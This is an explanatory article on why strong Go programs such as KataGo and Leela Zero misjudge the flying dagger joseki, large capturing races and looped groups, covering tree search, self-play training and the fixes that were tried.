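# Go programs' blind spots in the flying dagger joseki and in capturing races

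## Capturing races, corner openings and how a Go program judges them

Go is a board game in which two players each try to surround more of the board than the other. The strongest players today are computer programs that learned the game mostly by playing against themselves. Two of them, Leela Zero and KataGo, are free to download and play far better than human professionals. Yet both have blind spots, which are kinds of position they repeatedly misjudge, including some that an ordinary club player gets right. The best-known blind spots turned up in the flying dagger joseki, a very complicated corner opening, and in fights where large groups of stones race to capture each other, especially when one of the groups closes into a loop.

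A program that strong can still miss such things, partly because of the rules of Go but mostly because of how it selects which moves to search.

### The rules

A Go board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines, which cross at 361 points. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point, and stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones from the board. At the end, each side counts the points it occupies or surrounds, White adds a few points (typically 7.5) for having moved second, and the larger total wins.

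An eye is an empty point, or a small pocket of points, that a group encloses. The opponent may play into a one-point eye only if that move takes the group's last liberty. A group with two separate eyes can never be captured, since filling either one would leave the other open.

The ko rule forbids a player to retake a stone at once if that would restore the previous position. The player has to move elsewhere first, ideally with a threat that the opponent must answer, so a fight in one corner can depend on stones in another. Distant stones can also decide a ladder, in which a group down to one liberty extends, gains a second, and loses it again to the attacker's next stone. The chase runs diagonally across the board until the group reaches the edge and dies, or reaches a friendly stone and escapes.

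A joseki is an established sequence of corner moves that players regard as fair to both sides. Some are only four moves long, but others run to dozens and have side variations in which a player who makes a mistake loses badly.

### Counting a capturing race

A capturing race (*semeai* in Japanese) starts when two opposing groups can each survive only by capturing the other. Suppose Black's group has 5 liberties and White's has 4, with no eyes and no liberties in common. Black needs four moves to capture and White needs five. Even if White starts, Black's fourth move comes on turn eight, one turn before White's fifth. Black wins whoever begins, so a sensible White player plays elsewhere.

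If each group has four liberties, the side to move wins the race because it fills the opponent's last liberty on turn seven, one turn before the opponent could do the same. In general, the side to move wins if its group has at least as many liberties as the other, while the side that moves second needs one more. Miscounting by a single liberty can reverse the result, and when the groups are large, the result usually decides the game.

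Most races in real games are more complicated, often because the two groups share some liberties. *Semeai 101* (antti, 2021) gives a position in which Black has five liberties and White has seven, including three that they share. If White moves first, White captures. If Black moves first, Black cannot capture but can reach a *seki*, a standoff in which both groups live because neither side can safely fill the remaining shared liberties. *Counting liberties in Go capturing races* (Nakamura, 2009) quotes a rule for such cases from the computer scientist Martin Müller. When there are S shared liberties (S > 0) and the defender has no eye, an attacker who moves first wins with a lead of at least S − 1 in unshared liberties. If the defender has an eye, the attacker needs a lead of S. In the *Semeai 101* position, White has four unshared liberties to Black's two, so White's lead of 2 is exactly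 the minimum of S − 1.

Eyes also change the liberty count. In another of antti's examples, Black has seven visible liberties and White has four, but White has an eye and Black has none, so the shared liberties help only White and the true count is four against four. A big eye gives more liberties than it has points, because the defender keeps capturing the attacker's stones inside it and the attacker has to play there again. Wolf (2016), in *A Classification of Semeai with Approach Moves*, gives the net number of moves needed to fill an empty eye of Z points (Z above 1) as (Z − 1)(Z − 2)/2 + 2. That is five moves for a four-point eye and eight for a five-point eye.

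The attacker cannot fill some liberties straight away, because the stone played there would be captured. The attacker must first play a preparatory move, called an approach move. In Wolf's main example, White's group has three outside liberties, but Black would need seven moves to fill them all safely. A ko inside the race makes the count depend on threats elsewhere on the board, and Wolf leaves ko out to make exact formulas possible. David Wu, who wrote KataGo, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that three or four groups may be racing at once, and describes the range of cases as a combinatorial explosion.

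Wolf notes that capturing races are among the few positions in Go that a player can settle by counting, without reading out variations. Leela Zero and KataGo do not use a formula for counting races.

### How the programs choose a move

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that nobody found a successful way to write down by hand what makes a Go position good. A neural network therefore has to learn to judge positions. The standard method is the one that *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes for AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone.

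Leela Zero is an open-source rebuild of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor. Gian-Carlo Pascutto led the project, and volunteers supplied the computing power. Leela Zero's network receives only the stones of the current and seven previous positions, plus whose turn it is. KataGo uses the same approach with many improvements, and its network also receives some precomputed information, such as which stones an opponent can catch in a ladder. Wu (2020) reported in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that KataGo surpassed Facebook's ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors, using about a fiftieth of the computation. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, according to Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

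Given a board position, the network outputs a policy, which gives each possible move a probability of being worth playing, and a value, which estimates each side's chance of winning. A tree search uses the network to build a tree of possible continuations. Each step of the search, called a visit, starts from the position on the board and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The search adds that position, uses the network to evaluate it, and includes the new value in the running average of every move along the path. When the visits run out, the program normally plays the move with the most visits.

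At each fork on the way down, the search picks the move with the highest score:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average value of the positions examined so far after that move, from the viewpoint of the player choosing.
- P is the policy's probability for the move.
- N is the number of visits that all the moves at this fork have received together.
- n is the number of visits that this move has received.
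- c is a constant that sets how strongly the search favours exploring. KataGo used 1.1 in Wu's 2020 paper.

The second half of the formula is a bonus for plausible-looking moves that have had few visits. It grows slowly as the search visits other moves and shrinks when it visits the move itself. A move with no visits has no average yet, so Leela Zero and KataGo use the value of the current position minus a deduction. The deduction grows as the search visits more of the moves to which the policy gives high probability.

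This makes the search extremely selective, which accounts for much of its strength. In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million and did not lose a game.

### A move that waits for a million visits

An invented example shows the drawback of that selectivity. Suppose values run from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win) and c = 1. The program's favoured move has a value of 0.55 and has received nearly all the visits so far. The search has not tried a brilliant move elsewhere on the board, which has an assumed value of 0.45 and a policy probability of 0.0001.

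The favoured move's bonus soon becomes negligible, so its score stays at about 0.55. The untried move scores 0.45 + 0.0001 × √N, where N is the number of visits to other moves. Its score is 0.46 after 10,000 visits and reaches 0.55 only after about a million, which is when the program first tries it.

Cutting P to a tenth makes the wait a hundred times longer, so the wait would be only roughly 10,000 visits if P were 0.001 rather than 0.0001. One visit may not be enough. If the network values the position after the brilliant move at 0.40, that figure replaces the assumed 0.45 and the divisor in the bonus rises from 1 to 2. With P at 0.0001, the second visit then comes only when √N reaches 3,000, or nine million visits. If the network values the position at 0.70, the search switches to the move immediately.

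### Unsearched moves and misvalued positions

The formula can go wrong through P or through Q, and the two errors behave differently.

When a program misses a good move because it never searches it, the policy is at fault. The value output may be sound, and would show how good the move is if the search reached it. A human can often expose the error by playing the move on the board, and the program's estimate then jumps. Wang and colleagues describe the trouble with the flying dagger joseki this way, saying that certain variations contain crucial, unusual moves and that a player who misses them comes out behind.

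When a position is misvalued, the search examines it but the network evaluates it wrongly. Further visits help only if the search reaches positions that the network values correctly, and in a capturing race those can be many moves away. One of Nakamura's whole-board problems takes 49 moves to reach the actual capture, although the fight is effectively decided by move 11. Until the search gets deep enough, Q is an average of wrong values. Ladders cause the same difficulty on a smaller scale. They hardly branch, but they can run for dozens of moves, and Wang and colleagues report that programs still misread them with thousands of visits per move. Wu got around this in KataGo by having ordinary code work out the ladders and pass the result to the network. Looped groups are another example of misvalued positions.

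The two errors can also reinforce each other. If the network rates an endangered group as safe, the policy will tend to give a low probability to the move that would save it, and the search may not try that move until it is too late.

### Why self-play can leave both in place

Self-play training gives the program a chance to correct such errors, because it plays both sides and can punish its own weaknesses. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and that real self-play tends to find the easy exploits and teaches the program to resist them. Harder exploits can survive because of the data the network learns from.

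After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to reduce an error. For AlphaZero the main part of it is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the final result of the game and v is the value the network predicted. For each move a, π(a) is the share of visits the search gave it and p(a) is the policy's probability. The network learns to predict who will win and how the search will distribute its visits. Because the network plays better with search than without it, each round of training provides a slightly better player to imitate.

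A move that got no visits has π(a) = 0, so training never raises its probability, and lowers it as other moves gain. Searches during training are also small, far short of a million visits. AlphaZero used 800 visits a move, and KataGo's main run trained its policy on searches of 600 visits, later 1,000. Wu cites informal research suggesting that unless searches are fairly large, they seldom depart far enough from the existing policy to improve it.

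Both programs' designers knew about this problem, and the usual remedy is to add noise to the move probabilities. During self-play, KataGo replaces P with 0.75 · P + 0.25 · η, where η is a random share that falls mostly on a handful of moves. Wu found that even when noise raised a good move's probability, a poor first evaluation could stop the search from returning to it. KataGo therefore guarantees at least √(2 · P · N) visits to any move that has already had one. For example, if noise raises such a move's probability to 0.05, the move gets at least ten visits in a search of 1,000.

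The noise helps, but it applies only to the position on the board. A strong move hidden several steps into a corner sequence gets no boost until a self-play game reaches that position. If the line looks bad without the hidden move, neither side has a reason to play it.

Misvalued positions persist for a different reason. The value output learns from one result per game, and a loss alone doesn't show which part of the board caused it. KataGo reduces this problem by also training the network to predict who will own each point at the end. Rare positions still provide few examples. KataGo's 19-day main run produced about 4.2 million games, so a type of position that came up once in 100,000 games (a hypothetical rate) would have appeared about 42 times. In the interview with Go Magic, Wu partly attributes the network's errors with looped groups to their rarity, because it extrapolates incorrectly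 from ordinary groups.

Even when such a position arises in self-play, the network may learn to misjudge it, because it plays both colours. If it evaluates a capturable group as safe, the attacker may never start filling liberties and the defender may never add a protecting move. The group then survives to the end of the game, and the result goes into the training data as evidence that the group was safe.

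## The flying dagger joseki and the training that targeted it

Chinese Go players call a prepared surprise a flying dagger (飞刀). *Wu Yiming's Flying Dagger* (wolfking, 2018), a post on the forum Life In 19x19, describes it as a move that one player has researched at length and other professionals have hardly considered. It usually comes early in the game, often inside a joseki. An opponent who answers it badly has been "hit" by the dagger and will probably lose.

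The surprise rarely lasts. In wolfking's example, from August 2018, Wu Yiming caught Chu Ke'er with such a move, but Chu more or less recovered and lost after a later mistake in another corner. A day later Iyama Yuta used the same move in a Japanese title match. Other forum members traced it back to a Korean league game that June. Once professionals have worked out the best replies, such a move loses its advantage and may become one more variation of the joseki.

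The flying dagger named after Mi Yuting, a Chinese professional who was the world's top-rated player in October 2018, arises from the 3-3 invasion. In this invasion, a player enters a corner on the third line from both edges, beneath an opponent's stone on the fourth line from both. According to resigning in sente's *The 3-3 Invasion 1* (2021), playing it early is probably the most prominent change in Go strategy since DeepMind's AlphaGo. In the forum discussion *AI corner invasion patterns* (Knotwilg, 2019), the contributor macelee credits Mi with first finding the more complex variations and thinks they had already made some of the simpler ones obsolete.

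### How the joseki begins

Mi played the sequence as White against Tuo Jiaxi in the Chinese league on 10 October 2018. *These long 3-3 invasion joseki are getting out of hand* (Uberdude, 2018) diagrams the game and calls the joseki popular, so the game was not its first appearance. The post does not yet use the name "flying dagger".

Go coordinates use the letters A to T (skipping I) from left to right and the numbers 1 to 19 from bottom to top. Black starts with a stone at Q16, marked X below. White plays the odd-numbered moves and Black plays the even-numbered ones.

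```
    L M N O P Q R S T
19  . . . . . . . . .
18  . . 6 5 . . . . .
17  . . . 4 7 3 1 . .
16  . . . 8 9 X 2 . .
15  . . . . . . . . .
```

White invades at R17, Black blocks at R16, and White extends to Q17. Black jumps ahead to O17 to keep White in the corner. White attaches underneath at O18 and Black blocks again at N18. White then plays P17, Black extends to O16, and White cuts at P16.

The cut separates Black's stones at O16 and O17 from those at Q16 and R16. Both sides now have stones to rescue, and the fight moves out of the corner. In Mi's game it spread over more than half the board. A few moves later, White played P18, and Tuo chose an aggressive move at P12 over a safe defence at M17. A long ko and a capturing race followed, and Tuo resigned on move 220.

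David Wu, who posts on the forum as lightvector, thinks this joseki may be even more complex than the taisha and the avalanche, two notoriously complicated older joseki. Professionals still play it, and a reply to a copy of Wu's post *Flying dagger tesujis* gives the first game of Japan's 68th Oza title match as an example.

### What the programs missed

Wu published that post on 1 January 2021. *Flying dagger tesujis* (lightvector, 2021) explores some of the joseki's more surprising tesujis, or clever tactical moves. Wu found that some lines were very difficult, or outright blind spots, for programs "if trained without aid". Wu relied heavily on a specially trained program for the analysis and did not guarantee that all of it was correct. Wu therefore judged the mistakes of programs without this training mostly by the trained program's evaluations.

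Wang and colleagues attribute the trouble to crucial, unusual moves and list miscounting the liberties of large groups as a separate weakness. They add that other programs still play certain variations poorly, but they don't name any. Their list draws largely on discussion with Wu, so it does not independently confirm Wu's account.

Other evidence fits the explanation. *Updates and a New Run*, a post about KataGo by Jane Street, the trading firm that supported some of its training, lists blind spots for specific unusual shapes among the known weaknesses of otherwise superhuman programs. KataGo also had ordinary code for reading ladders before Wu began fixing its play in the joseki, so misread ladders cannot have been its whole problem.

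They did cause trouble for ELF OpenGo. Uberdude had the program analyse the game between Mi and Tuo with 5,000 playouts, and its estimate of who was winning swung back and forth late in the game. Uberdude thought it more likely that the program was misjudging the capturing race than that both professionals were making enormous mistakes. After every new move, ELF OpenGo initially evaluated a ladder at L11 as working for Black and had to spend playouts to correct this. The program was misjudging a position rather than failing to search a good move, and the error arose long after the opening sequence. Both kinds of error can occur in a game that starts with the flying dagger.

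There is little evidence on whether Leela Zero misplayed the flying dagger. In April 2019, Knotwilg observed that it still gave one of the older invasion sequences as its main line, after macelee had suggested that some of those were obsolete. Preferring another joseki is not a blunder, though, and may have been sound. *LZ misses a corner tesuji* documents a position where Leela Zero overlooked a strong corner move even after a fairly large search of 21,000 playouts. That position came from a well-advanced game and was unrelated to the flying dagger, so it does not show that Leela Zero made such mistakes in this joseki.

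### Starting games from outside positions

Wu described the repair in KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, the notes to release v1.4.2. KataGo had until then learned only from games that it generated itself. The new networks came from training in which human games and other outside sources supplied a varying 5 to 10% of the data, though only in the form of positions. The procedure was as follows:

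1. Wu supplied positions that KataGo would seldom or never reach by playing itself from an empty board, including positions from the flying dagger joseki.
2. Some self-play games started from these seeded positions, with KataGo choosing the moves for both sides.
3. Some positions came with a hint, a potentially good move that KataGo might not expect. The search had to examine that move more deeply than it otherwise would.
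4. The network trained on the results and searches from these games along with those from ordinary self-play.

KataGo was therefore not learning to copy human moves. It played the suggested lines out and learned from what happened.

A seeded position is useful even without a hint, because self-play adds noise to the move probabilities there from the first move, whereas an ordinary game might never reach it.

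Noise may still not be enough if the policy gives the right move almost no chance. In the earlier invented example, the brilliant move had a probability of 0.0001, and the search first tried it after about a million visits. Without noise, a training search of 1,000 visits would not try it.

Training then makes matters slightly worse. The network gives each move a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. Each training step pushes a move's raw score in proportion to

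π − p

where π is again the move's share of the visits and p its policy probability. For the unsearched move this is 0 − 0.0001, a very small push downwards.

Now suppose that a hint forces the search to look at the move, and the network values the resulting positions at 0.70, well above the favoured move's 0.55. The search then keeps returning to the move without further hints. If the move receives 600 of the 1,000 visits, the push becomes 0.6 − 0.0001, which is upwards and about 6,000 times as strong as before. Once training has raised the move's probability to 0.01, an ordinary search needs only about 100 visits to try it without a hint. If the hinted move is bad, the search rarely returns to it, and training does little to raise its probability.

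The game results also train the value output, so the same procedure can correct a misvalued position. We therefore cannot tell from the choice of remedy which output was at fault. An improvement in KataGo's play of the joseki would not prove that unsearched moves had been the only problem.

In June 2021, a forum member called emerus tried to make KataGo analyse known blind spots by attaching a bonus to the missed moves, but the bonus seemed to have no effect. Wu, posting as lightvector, explained in *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* that a bonus takes effect only after the search has given the move at least one playout. Until then, even an absurdly large bonus for playing in the extreme corner of an empty board would have no effect.

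### What the repair cost

In the release notes, Wu hoped that the new networks would understand the flying dagger "significantly better", but warned that their understanding might still be imperfect. Wu did not promise that they would be stronger, and said they might even be slightly weaker in some cases when playing other KataGo networks. Wu suggested that this might be because they had to spend effort on shapes that rarely came up in such games.

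KataGo's training history lists ratings for networks of three sizes, where more blocks mean a deeper network. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games for each one lost. They are based on a few tens of thousands of games among these and other versions, played at 1,200 visits a move. The training run used no outside data for its first 117 days, then experimented with it for the remaining 40.

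| Day of training | 20 blocks | 30 blocks | 40 blocks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 117, before outside data | 1529 | 1643 | 1687 |
| 129 | 1561 | 1651 | 1698 |
| 136.5 | 1547 | 1653 | 1680 |
| 145.5 | 1539 | 1648 | 1690 |
| 150, after a cut in the learning rate | 1577 | 1759 | 1788 |
| 157, after another cut | 1645 | 1908 | 1919 |

The ratings show no visible damage from outside data. The 40-block network was rated 3 points higher on day 145.5 than on day 117, which is no practical difference. Even the 18-point drop from 1698 to 1680 means the stronger version would be expected to score only about 53% against the weaker one.

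The outside positions may still have slowed progress. The 40-block network had gained 74 points in the three weeks before day 117, and over the next four weeks it gained almost nothing. But the 30-block network had already slowed, gaining only 24 points over the same three weeks. The jump to 1919 came after cuts in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network. KataGo's history attributes the large late gains "most definitely" to those cuts. Progress may have stalled because the learning rate was too high by then. Without a parallel run that had the same learning rate and no outside data, we can't tell how much the outside positions contributed to the stall.

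Wu was trying several uses of outside data during those weeks, so these figures do not isolate the effect of repairing one joseki. Games among KataGo networks are also a poor measure of the benefit, since many of the supplied positions seldom arise in them. The release notes give no score for the joseki before and after the training, but Wu uploaded many intermediate networks so that others could check how each new kind of data had changed KataGo's policy and evaluation in specific positions.

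### Asking players for more blind spots

This kind of repair depends on somebody noticing the blind spot. In the same June 2021 discussion, Wu asked players to send in any joseki blind spots they knew of, as game files with variations. By then Wu was adding such files to the training every month or so. KataGo would play out games starting from positions in the files. If it evaluated a move it had been missing as good, it would learn the move as it learned everything else.

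In reply, emerus said that bigger networks had probably fixed many of the known cases already, and asked how many playouts a program should get before a miss counted as a blind spot. Wu left that for players to decide based on their hardware. KataGo 1.9.1 also added some noise by default when analysing a game, which helped it find some of the missing moves. Wu still wanted those positions, because they were a sign that KataGo had less experience of a joseki than it should.

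Wu also warned that the real blind spot, or another one, may be deeper in the line than the move KataGo fails to find. Suppose that move A is good only because of a surprising follow-up, B, three turns later. A player notices that KataGo never considers A and supplies it as a hint. The search then examines A but gives B almost no probability, so it rates A as bad, and the training may confirm the mistake. The hint has to go in the position where B is the move to play.

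This makes it harder for an observer to tell the two kinds of error apart. At A, the program appears to have misjudged a position it searched, but the underlying fault is that it never tried B. Playing A and watching the estimate is therefore not enough to tell which error occurred, and someone has to follow the line until the estimate changes.

### A program that did not get the extra positions

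*Vision transformer* (Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues, 2024) describes a later Go program built at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Its training resembled AlphaZero's, but its network was a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network like those in KataGo and Leela Zero. The researchers wanted to know whether the convolutional design caused the errors with looped groups. Their training data did not include the positions KataGo had used to correct its play in the flying dagger, so the program gives some indication of what can happen without them.

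They estimated that the program was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits per move. At 65,536 visits, it beat the 7-dan professional Yilun Yang. It then played two games against Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional who had made a video about Mi Yuting's variations in 2019.

Li took Black in the first game and started the flying dagger at around move 8. KataGo's analysis, which Tseng and colleagues used for their commentary, shows White making slight inaccuracies up to move 33. The real trouble came immediately afterwards:

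- At move 34, White should have captured a single black stone and did not.
- At move 36, White had several better options, and the same capture was still one of them.
- At move 38, White should have played one space lower. Better still would have been to give up the stones on the left and play towards the centre.

By move 61 Black had a considerable advantage. White recovered a little in the lower right but never caught up, and Li won by resignation after 209 moves.

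For the rematch, Li agreed to avoid the joseki. The program, now Black, offered a chance to start it on move 11 anyway, and Li declined with a simpler move that KataGo rated very slightly worse. The game stayed close for a long time, and the program won by 4 points.

The first game is the expected result if a program without the special training had the old blind spot. But strong players lose for many reasons, and two evenly matched opponents would produce a loss and then a win a quarter of the time by chance. Li also changed colours between the games. The commentary does not report how many visits the program gave to the moves it missed, so it could have failed to search them or misjudged the resulting positions. Capturing a single stone is not especially unusual, so "unusual moves" are a less obvious explanation here than in Wu's examples.

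Comparing the program with KataGo doesn't isolate the effect of training on the joseki positions either, because the two programs also differ in network design and in the rest of their training. A controlled test would train two copies of the same network, one with those positions and one without, and have both play many games from White's cut at P16.

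## Why large capturing races and looped groups are misjudged

Blind spots in capturing races are harder to collect than those in joseki, because a race can start anywhere on the board and take almost any shape. When a program loses a race, it loses a large group, but the cause varies. The network may have miscounted the liberties of a sprawling group, the position may have contained a shape that rarely appears in ordinary games, or the network may have misjudged the group because it formed a loop.

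### Liberties on large groups

To find how many liberties a group has, a person counts each empty point next to it once. The networks in Leela Zero and KataGo contain no such procedure and have to learn a substitute. They are convolutional, so each layer computes new numbers for every point on the board from the numbers at that point and its close neighbours. In an online discussion of the looped-group error, Wu compared this to a game of telephone, since information crosses the board only by passing from neighbour to neighbour.

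In the 20-block network from KataGo's 19-day run, the first layer reaches two points in every direction and each of the next 40 reaches one point further. Information about a liberty at one edge therefore needs 17 layers to reach the opposite edge, and training has to tune each of those layers separately. Wu also gave KataGo layers that take averages and maximums over the whole board so that distant fights could influence a local decision, but a board-wide average does not show which group a liberty belongs to.

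Adding up each stone's empty neighbours can also miscount a group's liberties. In an L shape of three stones, away from the edge and other stones, the corner stone touches two empty points and the other two touch three each. That adds up to eight, but the group has only seven liberties because the point inside the L touches two of the stones. A few layers are enough to recognise a shape this small, and it appears constantly in training. A large group with many arms has many such overlaps, often in a combination that never appeared in training.

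Wu found that networks count well on small groups but badly on large, spiky ones. The known failures that Wang and colleagues describe also involved very large groups, in slightly unusual situations that an intermediate human player would have judged correctly.

Leela Zero's network receives no liberty counts, because its developers wanted to use as little human Go knowledge as possible. In the forum thread *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?*, a player describes a game in which Leela Zero estimated its chance of winning at up to 90% but overlooked the danger of filling one of its own liberties. Raising the search to 10,000 playouts did not help. The example doesn't show whether the network miscounted liberties or the search never tried the opponent's best reply.

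KataGo counts liberties with ordinary code and gives its network three inputs that mark the stones in groups with exactly one, two or three liberties. Wu reported that supplying liberty counts seemed to remove the blind spots for liberty shortages, although a program could still miss clever moves or misjudge whether a group was alive.

Wu also trained a version that lacked these inputs, the ladder inputs and several other Go-specific aids. After about two days of training, it was rated 1168, against 1329 for the full version. The 161-point gap is therefore a rough upper limit on what the liberty counts contributed, and they may have contributed much less.

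The network's inputs count liberties only up to three, so if a group with six liberties is racing one with eight, the network gets no count for either. The literal liberty count can also mislead when the attacker needs approach moves. Wu expects that networks mostly track the number of moves a capture would actually take, which is harder to define than the literal count and so harder to learn exactly.

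Even when the input marked a group's liberty count, the group was not always safe if KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues trained a program purely to beat KataGo, and partway through training it regularly won by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not loops. KataGo would often fill one of a group's last two liberties to keep two parts connected, and the opponent then captured everything. The input correctly marks two liberties before that move, but the network still has to calculate that the move leaves only one. A moderate search largely made up for this weakness, and the attack almost never worked at 4,096 visits per move.

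Ladders are difficult because of the distance they cover rather than counting. The groups in them are small, and Wu found that liberty counts helped little.

### A week of training on one problem

Liberty inputs did not make KataGo good at large races in strange shapes. In 2019, Wu tried training it on a single example, problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a 1713 problem collection compiled by Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, then Japan's strongest recognised player. According to Jane Street's account, many people consider problem 120 the deepest Go problem ever composed. Races between huge groups fill the whole board, and an early choice can matter 100 moves later.

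The problem centres on a *hanezeki*. Wu explains in the Go Magic interview that one side has more than a dozen connected stones with a single liberty left, but the other side cannot simply take them, because capturing at the wrong moment loses the larger race around them. In an ordinary game, such stones are nearly always as good as captured, so what a program has learned from ordinary games is misleading here. The existing programs, including KataGo's version from June 2019, failed almost completely on the problem.

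Wu continued training KataGo's strongest network for one week on the same 28 graphics processors as before:

- About 70% of self-play games started from the problem, and the other 30% were ordinary games that kept KataGo's general play in shape.
- Of the games from the problem, about one in six began at its starting position. The rest began at random points in earlier human solutions and in some of KataGo's own preferred lines.
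- White's compensation points varied so that KataGo considered each starting position roughly even. A one-point mistake could then decide the game.

KataGo received only positions, with no evaluations and none of the hints that Wu later used for the joseki.

During the week KataGo repeatedly switched between known human variations. It rediscovered the *guzumi*, one of the strangest moves in the human solution, only in the last few days. By the end it responded to differences of a single liberty in the main fights, and it confirmed most of the surprising human tactics. It also proposed three new moves. Black won by 3 points in the best known human line, while White won by 1 or 2 in KataGo's.

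KataGo still made some errors. In a few lines its estimate changed greatly once someone played the moves out, and in others it needed at least tens of thousands of playouts to settle on the apparently correct move. Volunteers later continued the training and analysis. According to the interviewer in Go Magic, the total time spent had reached about eleven months by February 2022, and the main line ran to 205 moves with White ahead by one point.

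The experiment is good evidence that this kind of network can learn to judge a very exact race. KataGo learned both to find moves it had been missing and to correct evaluations it had been getting wrong. But Wu ran the experiment informally, without a comparison run, and measured progress only on this one problem, so it doesn't show whether KataGo improved at other large races. Wu listed a more general remedy as future work.

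### Groups that close into a loop

Writing as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu attributed the error with looped, or cyclic, groups specifically to the group wrapping back to itself. Wu acknowledged that large races and kos can be hard for programs, but said that neither caused this error.

In Wu's explanation, the network learns a substitute for counting liberties. Suppose that each point in a group receives a subtotal from its neighbours, adds its own liberties and passes the result on. In Wu's illustration, a stone receives a subtotal of 3 from the east and 1 from the west, and has one liberty of its own to the north. It passes 4 to the west and 2 to the east, and the group's total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. This method gives the right total if the group branches like a tree, because every path ends, but on a loop a subtotal can travel all the way round and count the same liberties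 again.

In an invented example, a looped group with 6 liberties must race a group with 8, and there are no eyes or shared liberties. The looped group loses even if it moves first. If the network goes round the loop twice, it counts 12 liberties, and if three times, 18. The group then appears to be ahead by four or ten liberties when it is actually behind by two, so the program has no reason to use a move connecting it to safety. Even after the opponent has filled two liberties without a reply, the doubled count is still 8, which would be enough to win if the looped group moved next.

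To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which points it had already included. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code that works on trees but fails on loops because it follows connections without recording where it has been.

Self-play gives a network little pressure to learn the harder method. Small loops, such as the ring of stones around a one-point eye, are very common, and a network needs only a few layers to handle them. Wu estimates that large loops that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years.

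The faulty method is also sometimes right by luck, as with a shape called the two-headed dragon. Normally, an eye is false if the opponent can force the group to fill it by threatening stones that depend on that point for their connection. A rule of thumb in the Go Magic interview treats an eye as false when the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. A two-headed dragon has two eyes that look false by this rule, but the group lives because its loop connects the stones around each eye by another route. A program that overrates looped groups will therefore judge some of them correctly, and those games will not correct its error.

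### Evidence for the loop-counting hypothesis

The most direct evidence comes from editing positions. Wu found that KataGo's error disappeared in many positions when the surrounding group no longer formed a loop, even if the group inside remained surrounded. It made no difference whether most of the liberties lay outside the loop or between the two groups. A commenter objected that miscounting could not fully explain the error, because KataGo solves simpler problems with interior liberties. Wu replied that this supported the hypothesis, since those problems contain no large loop.

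Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and another independently trained program, MiniGo, also badly misjudged looped groups when Wu tried test positions by hand. The fault is therefore unlikely to be specific to KataGo's code or training run.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with very small changes. In one position from a real game, they broke the loop by changing the colour of a single stone. The liberty counts, the fate of every group and the best next moves stayed the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

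They then looked inside the network, where each layer produces 256 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each point on the board. At layer 25, the numbers for the looped and unlooped positions were fairly similar. At layer 26, a few channels differed across the entire board, two of them especially strongly. The same two stood out when the researchers compared this network with a later one that had trained on looped positions. Neither differed unusually when they changed a stone in a position where the loop was already broken.

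These channels clearly respond to loops, but that does not show that they count liberties. A network that treated every large loop as safe might produce the same pattern. Wang and colleagues also caution that the channels may not be the root cause, because the network with the extra training already differed noticeably at earlier layers. They suggest intervening on the channels in future work, which could show whether changing them changes KataGo's judgement.

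Some details fit the simplest version of the hypothesis less well. In one game, KataGo misjudged a loop that was missing a stone, although a count that followed only connected stones would have stopped at the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network probably still treated the shape as a loop, which would make sense if it treats stones as connected when the opponent has no practical way to separate them.

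KataGo's inputs also mark groups with two or three liberties, yet in its losses to the program trained against it, KataGo often remained confident until one move before the capture. Wu's hypothesis covers both miscounted liberties and miscounted eyes, but miscounted eyes could explain this confidence better, because a group that appears to have two eyes looks permanently safe even with only two liberties left. With one liberty left, the group would no longer look safe, but by then the search can also find the capture directly, so the timing alone doesn't prove that KataGo miscounted the eyes.

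Wu originally thought that the convolutional design helped to explain the error, but did not know whether a transformer would do better. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this with FAR.AI's vision transformer, the program that played Ryan Li. Looped groups beat it too, so the error does not depend on convolution. The paper describes self-play as a likely remaining cause, because a program that faces only its own equal may stop exploring and settle on a faulty way of judging groups. The result is also consistent with Wu's other argument, that large loops are too rare to make the correct method worth learning, since a transformer could learn the same shortcut from the same kind of games.

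The mechanism is still not established. Wu was more than 70% confident that the general picture was right, but called the specific counting rule a hypothesis "without explicit evidence or confirmation".

### Too many kinds of race

In the interview, Wu is more pessimistic about fixing these errors by supplying examples. Go Magic published the interview on 23 March 2026, edited from an *All Things Go* podcast conversation. The conversation is probably older, since the interviewer says the research on attacking KataGo had come out a year or two earlier.

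By then, training on extra positions had enabled KataGo to correctly judge the vast majority of the looped groups it used to get wrong. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because each feature of a race multiplies the number of cases. As an example with invented limits, suppose two groups each have 1 to 10 unshared liberties, which gives 100 combinations. Allowing 0 to 5 shared liberties makes 600. If each group can also have no eye, a small eye or a big eye, there are 5,400, and if each can need zero, one or two approach moves, there are 48,600. Either side may move first, with or without a ko, which makes 194,400. This count leaves out loops, third and fourth groups, and the shapes and locations of the stones.

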